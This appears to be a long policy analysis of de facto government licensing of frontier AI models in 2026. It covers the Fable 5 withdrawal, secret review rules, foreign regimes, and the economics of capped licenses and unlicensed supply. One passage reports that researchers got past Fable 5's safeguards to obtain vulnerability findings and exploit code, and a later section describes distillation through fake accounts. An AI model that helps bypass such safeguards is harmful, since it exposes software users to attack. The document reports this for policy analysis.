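No American law requires a license to train or release an AI model. Since June 2026, however, federal officials have forced two leading models off the market and limited who could be the first customers of a third. The government has kept its main rules for frontier models secret, whereas hospitals that must get a certificate of need can read the rules they have to meet.

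### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two months after Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers, announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) describes a review with four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
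2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before a release to selected partners, which may itself come well before the public release.

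The order does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that disclaimer applies only to the section on model review, so it does not limit the powers officials hold under other laws. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the order stopped short of formal licensing, and warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models too narrowly.

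### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few partners for defending computer systems. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

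The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested reproduced the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although it says the government's own AI testing center agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day.

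The June order was a license requirement, which the president's officials imposed on two products of a single company ten days after he had disclaimed any such requirement. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" to export the two models. Under export law, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export.

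### What customers and rivals did

Most customers seem to have switched to an older model and kept working. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked the GitHub pull requests, or proposed changes to software projects, of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its three days on sale. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3 percent of their pull requests named it. During the withdrawal, 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

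Hua compared this group with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5, measuring the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the real effect may be zero. The Fable 5 users did not slow down either, each opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 afterwards.

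This measure would miss many benefits of a better model. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors approved 95 percent of the successful changes themselves, and more than nine in ten had succeeded before Fable 5 existed, leaving little room for improvement. The study gives good evidence that ordinary coding continued, but little evidence about the hardest tasks.

In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, only 26.9 percent of the group's pull requests named it. Some users may have decided they did not need it, but Anthropic also let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on the model and then charged extra for it from July 8. The new filter also sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

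In mid-June a Chinese rival, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can run by downloading its trained parameters. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent in a day, and the company reminded the public that frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable", as Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.

The best traffic figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch among hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, reported that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week it released Fable 5 to 17.6 percent two weeks later, while GLM's share rose from zero to 6.7 percent. These figures overstate both changes. Anthropic's share was 19.1 percent the week before the release, so the net drop was 1.5 percentage points. The GLM figure seems to omit an older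 version, GLM-5.1, which already handled about 63 billion tokens (units of text) a day, or nearly 2 percent of the traffic.

American companies had also been moving to Chinese models for months because they were cheaper. According to Quartz (2026), they had sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter more than doubled in June, but its main example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, switched to save money. GLM-5.2 came out days after the withdrawal at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase was due to the withdrawal and how much to a cheap new product. The research firm Gartner thought the immediate impact was limited because organizations had had only three days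 to start using Fable 5.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It also said such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI released the models publicly on July 9.

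People disagree about whether the government approved anything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had lifted its restrictions, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, cited two unnamed people who said officials had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models. The White House denied that it approves releases.

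In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June withdrawal turned every later request into an implicit threat. The timing only partly supports him. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI may have cooperated without the threat, but developers now know what the government can do if they refuse a request.

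The detailed rules for the voluntary review were due by August 1. An official told reporters in early August that they were final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one provision, the exemption named in its title. In October, Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

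### Duties in California, the European Union and China

California and the European Union regulate frontier developers without requiring a license. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, but they don't need permission to release a model.

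The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not approve models before release.

China comes closest to licensing. A company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025 and had set no limit, so registration is in practice an uncapped license. The requirement applies only to services for the public, so a company can train a model for research without registering it.

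### What the licensing proposals would license

None of the main proposals sets a fixed number of licenses. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. Licensed developers would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. Both plans would license every developer that met the standard. In 2025, however, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

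*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, goes further. It would require separate licenses to train powerful models, run large computing centers and put a licensed model to new uses. The rules would tighten in tiers as computation rose, and no company could train a model above the top limit. The plan also includes a single international laboratory for advanced work, the closest any of these proposals comes to a numerical limit on developers.

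In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed that no developer be allowed to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, or to run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Any number of companies could work below those limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most recent plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November 2026. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training is close to a license, except that developers could presumably go ahead unless the government objected. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

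A capped licensing regime for frontier AI is therefore hypothetical. Its effects still matter, because a regime with no limit on the number of licenses can become capped without anyone proposing a cap.

### How an uncapped license can become capped

Officials with wide discretion can hold the number of licenses steady by refusing newcomers, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines. American officials now have similar discretion over frontier models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* complained that "vibes" rather than clear rules were guiding important business decisions. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model but denies it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it.

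Slow review has the same effect. Suppose a regulator has two teams that each need 60 days to examine a model, so together they can examine about 12 a year. If developers submit 20 a year, the backlog grows by eight every year. A legislature could create this cap by declining to fund a third team. The delay would hurt AI developers more than most applicants, because a model that waits six months may be out of date when it reaches the market.

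A moratorium on new frontier models would also act as a cap if it left current models on sale, much as New York's freeze exempted existing app-car licenses. It would work as a closed registry for as long as it lasted.

### Five things a cap could limit

| Cap on | What the rule would fix | What could still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The number of companies that may train frontier models | Each company's models and sales |
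| Models | A list of models released by a cut-off date | Use of each listed model, and the tools around it |
| Training computation | The total that all developers may use for training in a year | The ability developers get from each unit of computation |
| Serving computation | The total that developers may use to run models for customers | The number of answers from each unit of computation |
| Customers | Which organizations may use a model, or how many | How much each of them uses it |

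A cap on developers would resemble the entry licenses that Barichello described, which gain value whenever the holder finds a way to sell more.

A cap that grandfathered existing models would need a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a registry might list them once or twice. Fable 5 came back in July with a new filter. Few people would call that a new model, but if further training also counted as an update, a developer could improve a listed model without limit. Owners of registered machine guns already do something similar when they replace everything except the registered part.

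A limit on training computation can apply to each model or to the whole industry. Aguirre's ceiling applies to each model, so it leaves room for any number of developers. Only a yearly total for the industry would create a scarce permit, because it would have to be divided among companies, as EPA divided CFC allowances, and any computation one company used would be unavailable to its rivals.

A cap on serving computation would limit how much work customers could get from already-trained models. Developers can use many of the same chips for training and serving, so a regulator that capped only one use would need to know how developers were using the chips.

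American officials have tried only one kind of cap, a limit on customers, and only briefly. About 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 in late June. On June 26, the government approved a set of American organizations to regain access to Mythos 5, before it lifted the wider controls.

### The moving frontier

Any of these caps would need a definition of a frontier model. The Center for American Progress uses a relative definition, a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. A regulator could instead choose a fixed threshold, and the choice would change what a cap does over time.

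Suppose the best model scores 60 on some test and the record rises by 10 points a year. One country requires a license for any model that scores at least 55, and another requires one for any model within 5 points of the best. Each allows only five licensed developers. Under the fixed threshold, more companies become able to reach 55 every year, and the cap keeps all but five of them out. After a few years it would restrict ordinary products without any change to the rule. Under the relative threshold, a sixth company can always sell a model slightly more than 5 points behind the best, so the cap stays about as strict as when it began.

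The relative definition also makes grandfathering worth less. A model that scores 60 today would drop out of the licensed category after about six months, and any company could then sell an equally capable one. Owners of registered machine guns don't face competition from newly made guns in this way.

Who needs a license also depends on how far behind the best models a model can be and still fall under the definition. Gordon reported in June that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, estimated it was three to six months behind. By that estimate, a six-month cutoff would cover DeepSeek but a two-month cutoff would not.

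California and the EU use computation because it is easier to measure than ability. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, such as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations can therefore miss some of the strongest models.

Tests of ability avoid that problem, but the June withdrawal shows how hard it is to choose the test. If Anthropic's account is right, small and older models could do what had alarmed the government, so a threshold based on that behavior would have covered them too. Under Trump's order the tests are also classified, and a developer has to ask whether its model is over the threshold. The reported exemption for cheaper open models depends on price and openness, which have little to do with how dangerous a model is. A capped regime that copied the exemption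 would not cover the kind of model that many American companies were already turning to in June.

### When a license becomes a protected interest

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's or company's property without due process of law. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a government benefit counts as property only if the claimant has a legitimate claim of entitlement to it under an existing rule, not just a hope of receiving it. A year earlier, in *Bell v. Burson*, the Court had held that a state may not take away a driver's license without a fair procedure.

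These cases suggest that a cap would leave applicants with weaker legal claims than holders. Under an uncapped license with clear standards, a company that meets the standards can argue that it is entitled to a license. Under a cap it probably can't, because the regulator may refuse a company that meets every requirement. A holder has a much stronger claim if the regulator can revoke its license only for good cause. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process the holder gets by weighing its interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's needs. In an emergency, officials can often act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

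A cap would also make applicants compete for a limited number of licenses. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), two companies had applied for licenses for radio stations that would have interfered with each other. The Supreme Court held that the FCC could not grant one application before hearing the other. A regulator with one frontier license left would probably have to compare all the qualified applicants, which would take longer than judging each on its own.

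American AI developers currently hold no such license, and Trump's order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that completes the voluntary review gains no legal claim to release its model. Anthropic might have argued that the June directive damaged property it already had, such as its contracts with customers. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company forced to give up wind farm projects on national security grounds had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Most other legal challenges would have been difficult, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions. Anthropic chose to comply and work with the government.

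Anthropic wants Congress to create a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Congress could also declare that a frontier license is not property, much as EPA has done for refrigerant allowances. That would weaken claims for compensation, but a holder would probably still have a right to a fair hearing before losing the license. Judging by the ruling against Chicago's taxi owners, a holder would also have little ground to object if the government licensed more competitors.

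The First Amendment could be a greater obstacle to a cap. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is a form of speech. If it is, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, suggests that a licensing agency would have to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of justifying a refusal. An agency might be able to justify a refusal when a model fails a safety test, but if the model passed, it would be much harder to justify one on the ground that no licenses were left.

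## What a cap would do to the price of frontier AI

Only one person at a time can fire a registered machine gun, and a New York cab carries one party of passengers. If a government fixes the number of either, extra demand can only raise the price or lengthen the wait. But a licensed AI model can serve millions of people at once, because its developer can copy the trained parameters onto many computers. Its supply is limited by how many computers the developer can obtain.

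A cap on the number of developers or models raises prices only by weakening competition among sellers, because it does not limit how much AI people can buy. A cap on the computation that developers use to serve customers limits that amount, as DEA quotas limit the grams of a medicine, and could cause shortages.

### Prices without a cap

AI prices are falling so fast that a cap could harm buyers by slowing the fall, even if no price rose. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could answer PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6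 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents each.

The price of reaching a given score fell 75-fold a year when the score was new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first companies to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

Other researchers measure slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also follows the price of a fixed level of performance. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales on OpenRouter, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collects about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers.

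| Source | What it measures | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | Falls 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given level of performance | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price of equal ability, weighted by what customers use | Falls about 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token, adjusted for quality | Falls about 2-fold |
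| Zhu | Price per completed task | No longer falls |

The figures differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score even if few people buy it, while Zhang and colleagues give more weight to popular models. The last row differs because newer models reason at length before answering and so use more tokens per task. Zhu also found that the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated rate by two thirds of the whole decline.

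A cap's effect depends more on why the price of ability fell than on exactly how fast it fell. Zhang and colleagues found that developers seldom change the price of a model once it is on sale. Weighted by use, the prices of existing models rose about 11 percent a year because low launch prices ended for two popular models. Ability became cheaper because new models offered more of it per dollar.

### Competition at the top

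In June 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, according to Contrary Research's *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance*, an investor's newsletter. OpenAI's frontier model GPT-5.5 cost about 36 times as much for input and more than 100 times as much for output. Yet roughly 95 percent of business use still ran on frontier models.

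*State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, likewise found that demand responds only weakly to price and that developers of closed models keep their pricing power in critical work. Habit may explain some of this loyalty. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, most of the programmers in Hua's study went back to an older model and got as much done.

Only a few companies compete for the top position. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its index of AI ability in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's list of past records, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also held the lead for about two weeks in the spring of 2025, before OpenAI's o3 passed it. Competition is still intense. Zhang and colleagues counted about eleven new models a year that ranked in the top tenth for ability when they came out.

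A cap set near the current number of leading developers might have no effect at first, like New York's original limit on taxi medallions. It would begin to affect prices once it kept out a company that would otherwise have entered the market.

### Caps on developers and models

A cap on developers most resembles the old federal limits on airlines and trucking companies, which kept newcomers out but let each existing carrier grow. Unlike a taxi medallion, which covers one cab, a developer's license would cover as many copies of its models as the developer could run. Customers would therefore have fewer sellers to choose from, but the cap would not fix the supply.

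The demand model that Zhang and colleagues use gives a rough idea of how prices respond to fewer sellers. Leaving out a term for customers who buy fewer tokens when prices rise, it reduces to

(p − c) / p = 1 / (λ(1 − S))

where p is a company's price, c its cost of serving a customer, S its share of the whole market, and λ how readily customers switch when the price goes up. Suppose λ is 3.

| Market | Share of each licensed company | Price |
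|---|---|---|
| Five licensed companies | 20% | 1.7 times the cost of serving |
| Two licensed companies | 50% | 3 times |
| Two licensed companies, with unlicensed products serving half the market | 25% | 1.8 times |

If λ is 3, cutting the number of sellers from five to two raises the price by three quarters. Almost all of that increase disappears if unlicensed products take half the market. The value of 3 is invented, because the researchers' own estimate of λ, about 0.7, is too low for the formula to give a sensible price. They think their estimate may be too low because expensive models have advantages they could not measure. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

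Certificate-of-need laws kept competitors out of American hospital markets without clearly raising prices, which is a reason for some caution in predicting that a cap would raise AI prices. But the effect could be larger for AI because developers, unlike hospitals, set their own prices.

A closed list of models would resemble the machine gun registry but affect prices differently. The owner of a listed model could make any number of copies, unlike the owner of a registered M16, so scarcity would not drive up its price. Buyers would instead miss out on the cheaper models that would have replaced it.

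That loss could be large. Suppose a job costs $100 today. If prices for equal ability kept falling by 71 percent a year, the rate that Zhang and colleagues found, the same job would cost about $8 in two years. If customers could buy only models already on sale, whose prices fell by an average of 14 percent a year counting every model equally, it would cost about $74. Buyers would pay roughly nine times as much as without the registry, even though no seller had raised a price. The true gap would probably be smaller, because companies that couldn't compete by releasing new models would have more reason to cut prices on old ones. It would shrink further if the rules let developers keep training listed models.

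### Caps on computation and customers

A yearly limit on training computation for the whole industry would resemble the allowances for ozone-depleting chemicals, but developers need training only to make new models. Existing models would keep running, and they might become cheaper for a while, because companies could use many of the chips freed from training to serve customers. Better models would arrive more slowly, as under a closed list, but the slowdown would be smaller because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation.

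A cap on serving computation would most directly limit the quantity supplied, and current shortages suggest how that would affect customers. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In November Amazon's chief executive said customers had already reserved most of the large blocks of capacity in its cloud business through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Some AI startups, however, have more servers than they can use, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

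Developers have responded to the shortage partly by rationing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while its coding assistant was gaining users. When compute is scarce, subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee face limits on use, much as patients under the DEA's quotas find that the pharmacy has run out. Customers who pay by the token could face higher prices instead.

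Serving models gets more efficient over time, so a fixed cap on computation would allow more use each year. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computation therefore did almost 1.8 times as much work. If a regulator froze serving computation while efficiency kept improving at that rate and demand grew fourfold, developers could meet only about 44 percent of demand after a year. Part of the efficiency gain comes from newer chips, so developers would meet even less of the demand if the rules kept them from replacing old ones.

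Under such a cap, developers would have reason to sell their limited computation to whoever pays the most per unit, just as drug companies favor the versions that earn the most per gram. Free users would probably lose access first. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) calculated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI used 40 to 50 percent of its serving computation on free users in 2025. Other customers would move to smaller models, which need less computation per answer.

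The cap would also have to apply well beyond the best-known developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A limit on those five alone would leave most chips free to run other companies' models, though their share may grow. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who expects Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip.

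A cap on customers would divide the market in two, as the 1986 machine gun law did. Approved customers might pay the ordinary price, while everyone else would have to find a way around the rule. An approved organization could make a lot of money by reselling its access, as the police chief in Adair, Iowa, tried to do with guns. Approved customers would also have to cover development costs. If a developer spent $5 billion on a model and could sell it to only 100 organizations, each would have to pay $50 million on top of the cost of serving it.

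### What a license would be worth

Suppose a license lets its holder earn $1 billion a year more than it could in an open market. The license's value depends almost entirely on how long that extra income lasts. If an unlicensed rival catches up after three months, the holder collects an extra $250 million. If the law protects the extra income forever and the interest rate is 5 percent, the license is worth $1 billion divided by 0.05, or $20 billion.

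| How long the rent lasts | Value of the license |
|---|---|
| Three months | $250 million |
| One year | About $1 billion |
| Ten years | About $7.7 billion |
| Forever | $20 billion |

Under the valuation formula used for other permits, buyers who thought the protection had a 20 percent chance of ending each year would pay $4 billion.

A license could also outlast any one model. If its holder regained the lead for three months every year, it would collect $250 million a year in rent, which would be worth $5 billion if it continued forever. Rivals would take back the rent for the other nine months of each year.

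The value of a license therefore depends on whether the cap also applies to rivals. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the closed ones, so a national cap that didn't cover them would leave the license holder with roughly the three-month rent. App-based cars, which the medallion cap didn't cover, similarly reduced the value of New York's medallions. Each license would be worth far more under a cap that covered every capable developer in the world, even if the number of licenses were the same.

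License holders would also compete with one another. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the lost share. If all those companies held licenses, the cap would do little to slow the loss. Zhang and colleagues' model also implies that licensed models would keep losing share even if every company selling closed models stopped improving them, as long as the open-weight alternative got better.

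### The months after release

Waiting for a license could lose AI developers money even if the license itself were free. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, made this argument in June 2026, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Developers spend enormous sums on training and recover much of the money in the few months when a model is among the best on the market. After that, competitors arrive and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," Ball wrote. Ball added that investors are building data centers on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved customers.

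OpenAI's finances show what such a window can be worth. Sevilla and colleagues examined the 18 weeks in 2025 when GPT-5 was the company's main model. OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computation to serve customers, leaving about $2 billion. That did not cover the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in just the four months before the release. Google had arguably surpassed GPT-5 within three months.

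Two billion dollars over 18 weeks is about $110 million a week. If a 30-day review had shortened that window without delaying any rival, OpenAI could have lost almost a quarter of the $2 billion. A six-month wait for a license would have lasted longer than the whole window. In the invented example above, a one-month delay would cut the license holder's $250 million to about $167 million.

The loss from a month's delay would probably be smaller, because the $6 billion includes all of OpenAI's revenue, and many subscribers would have kept paying for its older models. If every developer faced the same delay, each release would come later, but so would the release that displaced it, and the window would stay about as long. Ball's argument applies best when a delay falls on one company, or on licensed companies but not their unlicensed rivals.

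The window may also be wider than Ball suggests. Frontier models lose their share of revenue quickly, but the market grows so fast that the typical model still on sale a year later earned only about 8 percent less on OpenRouter than it had earlier. OpenRouter's data may overstate this growth. If the market grew only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the decline would be 67 to 78 percent.

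A cap might help developers recover their costs, since companies with fewer competitors can charge more. Sevilla and colleagues note that profits are often high in markets with few sellers. The extra money could pay for research or safety work, but a cap alone would not require license holders to spend it that way.

### Selling, renting and merging

The rules would determine whether anyone could buy a frontier license separately from the company that held it. A regulator that had examined one company's safety practices would have a good reason to forbid it to sell the license to another, as the DEA forbids drug companies to sell their quotas. Renting would be harder to prevent. A license holder could take payment to train a model to an unlicensed company's design and release it under the holder's own name, much as New York drivers without a plate rent cars that have one. The regulator would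 have to decide who was responsible if the model proved dangerous.

A ban on selling licenses would not stop anyone from buying a company that held one. Suppose the company is worth $3 billion without the license. If the license brought in a permanent rent of $1 billion a year, the company would be worth $23 billion. If that rent lasted only three months, it would be worth $3.25 billion. The buyer would also get the company's models and its researchers' know-how. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier model loses 96 percent of its revenue share in its first year, while the ability a developer carries into its next models loses 40 to 50 percent of its value in a year. So in a fast-moving market, a buyer would pay mostly for the people and the license.

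The highest bidder might be another license holder, because the purchase would also remove a competitor. In the invented market of five equal companies, two that merged and kept all their customers would have a 40 percent share, and under the formula their price would rise from 1.7 to about 2.3 times the cost of serving. In an open market, a new company might enter and undo some of that increase, but a cap would prevent this. In Koh's model of Singapore's car certificates, trade in permits also left the market more concentrated.

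As a safeguard, American broadcasting law requires a company to get the Federal Communications Commission's approval before taking control of a licensed broadcaster. An AI regulator with the same power could approve a merger between two license holders on condition that they give up one of their licenses, which the regulator could then offer to a newcomer.

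## Unlicensed supply: foreign models, open weights, copying and smuggled chips

A license to sell frontier AI is worth little if customers can get a comparable model from an unlicensed supplier. Such supply could come from foreign developers, from models trained on a licensed model's answers, from stolen weights or resold access, and from chips that reach buyers the rules exclude. These channels differ widely in cost and in how easily a regulator would notice them.

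### Foreign developers and open weights

A national cap binds only developers the government can reach. Developers elsewhere can keep training and selling models. If they publish a model's weights, customers can run it on their own or rented computers, and nobody can recall the copies. The closest precedent is New York's app-based cars.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match the scores of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag since January is four months.

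*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months when the test questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. A customer with an unusual task should probably expect a lag closer to eight to ten months.

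The gap between open and closed models used to be wider. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* reports that open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until July 2024. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Open-weight models are also cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At its launch in October it scored 55 on an independent index, against 58 for Opus 5.5. Running it privately is harder. Its predecessor, built on the same base, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Most customers would therefore pay a hosting company, which a government can find and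 regulate if the company operates in its country.

A government could ban domestic companies from using unlicensed models, and large companies would probably obey. It could also refuse Amazon a license for the next Ergo. But it couldn't withdraw the Ergo weights that people have already downloaded, and it would struggle to detect a small firm or an individual using them.

Foreign models would also bypass any safety tests required for a license. Some foreign developers take precautions voluntarily. Moonshot, for example, measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. But these precautions are uneven. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

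### Distillation through fake accounts

Developers routinely distill their own models by training smaller, cheaper versions on the larger models' answers. Fortune (2026) reported that companies disagree about whether distilling a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms of service, is theft or ordinary industry practice.

Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic. The figures below are from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), and ThePrint's coverage of Anthropic's September findings.

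| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000, shared among DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| Moonshot | Before February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| MiniMax | Before February 2026 | Over 13 million | (as above) |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

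The two Alibaba counts are hard to reconcile because they differ by at least 122 million exchanges. Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day. Even at that rate every day from June 24, when the first count became public, to the end of July, the total would have grown by only about 114 million. Either the first count stopped well before June 24 or Anthropic later attributed more traffic to Alibaba. Attribution involves judgment, and Anthropic sells competing products and campaigns for the export controls that these figures help justify.

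OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

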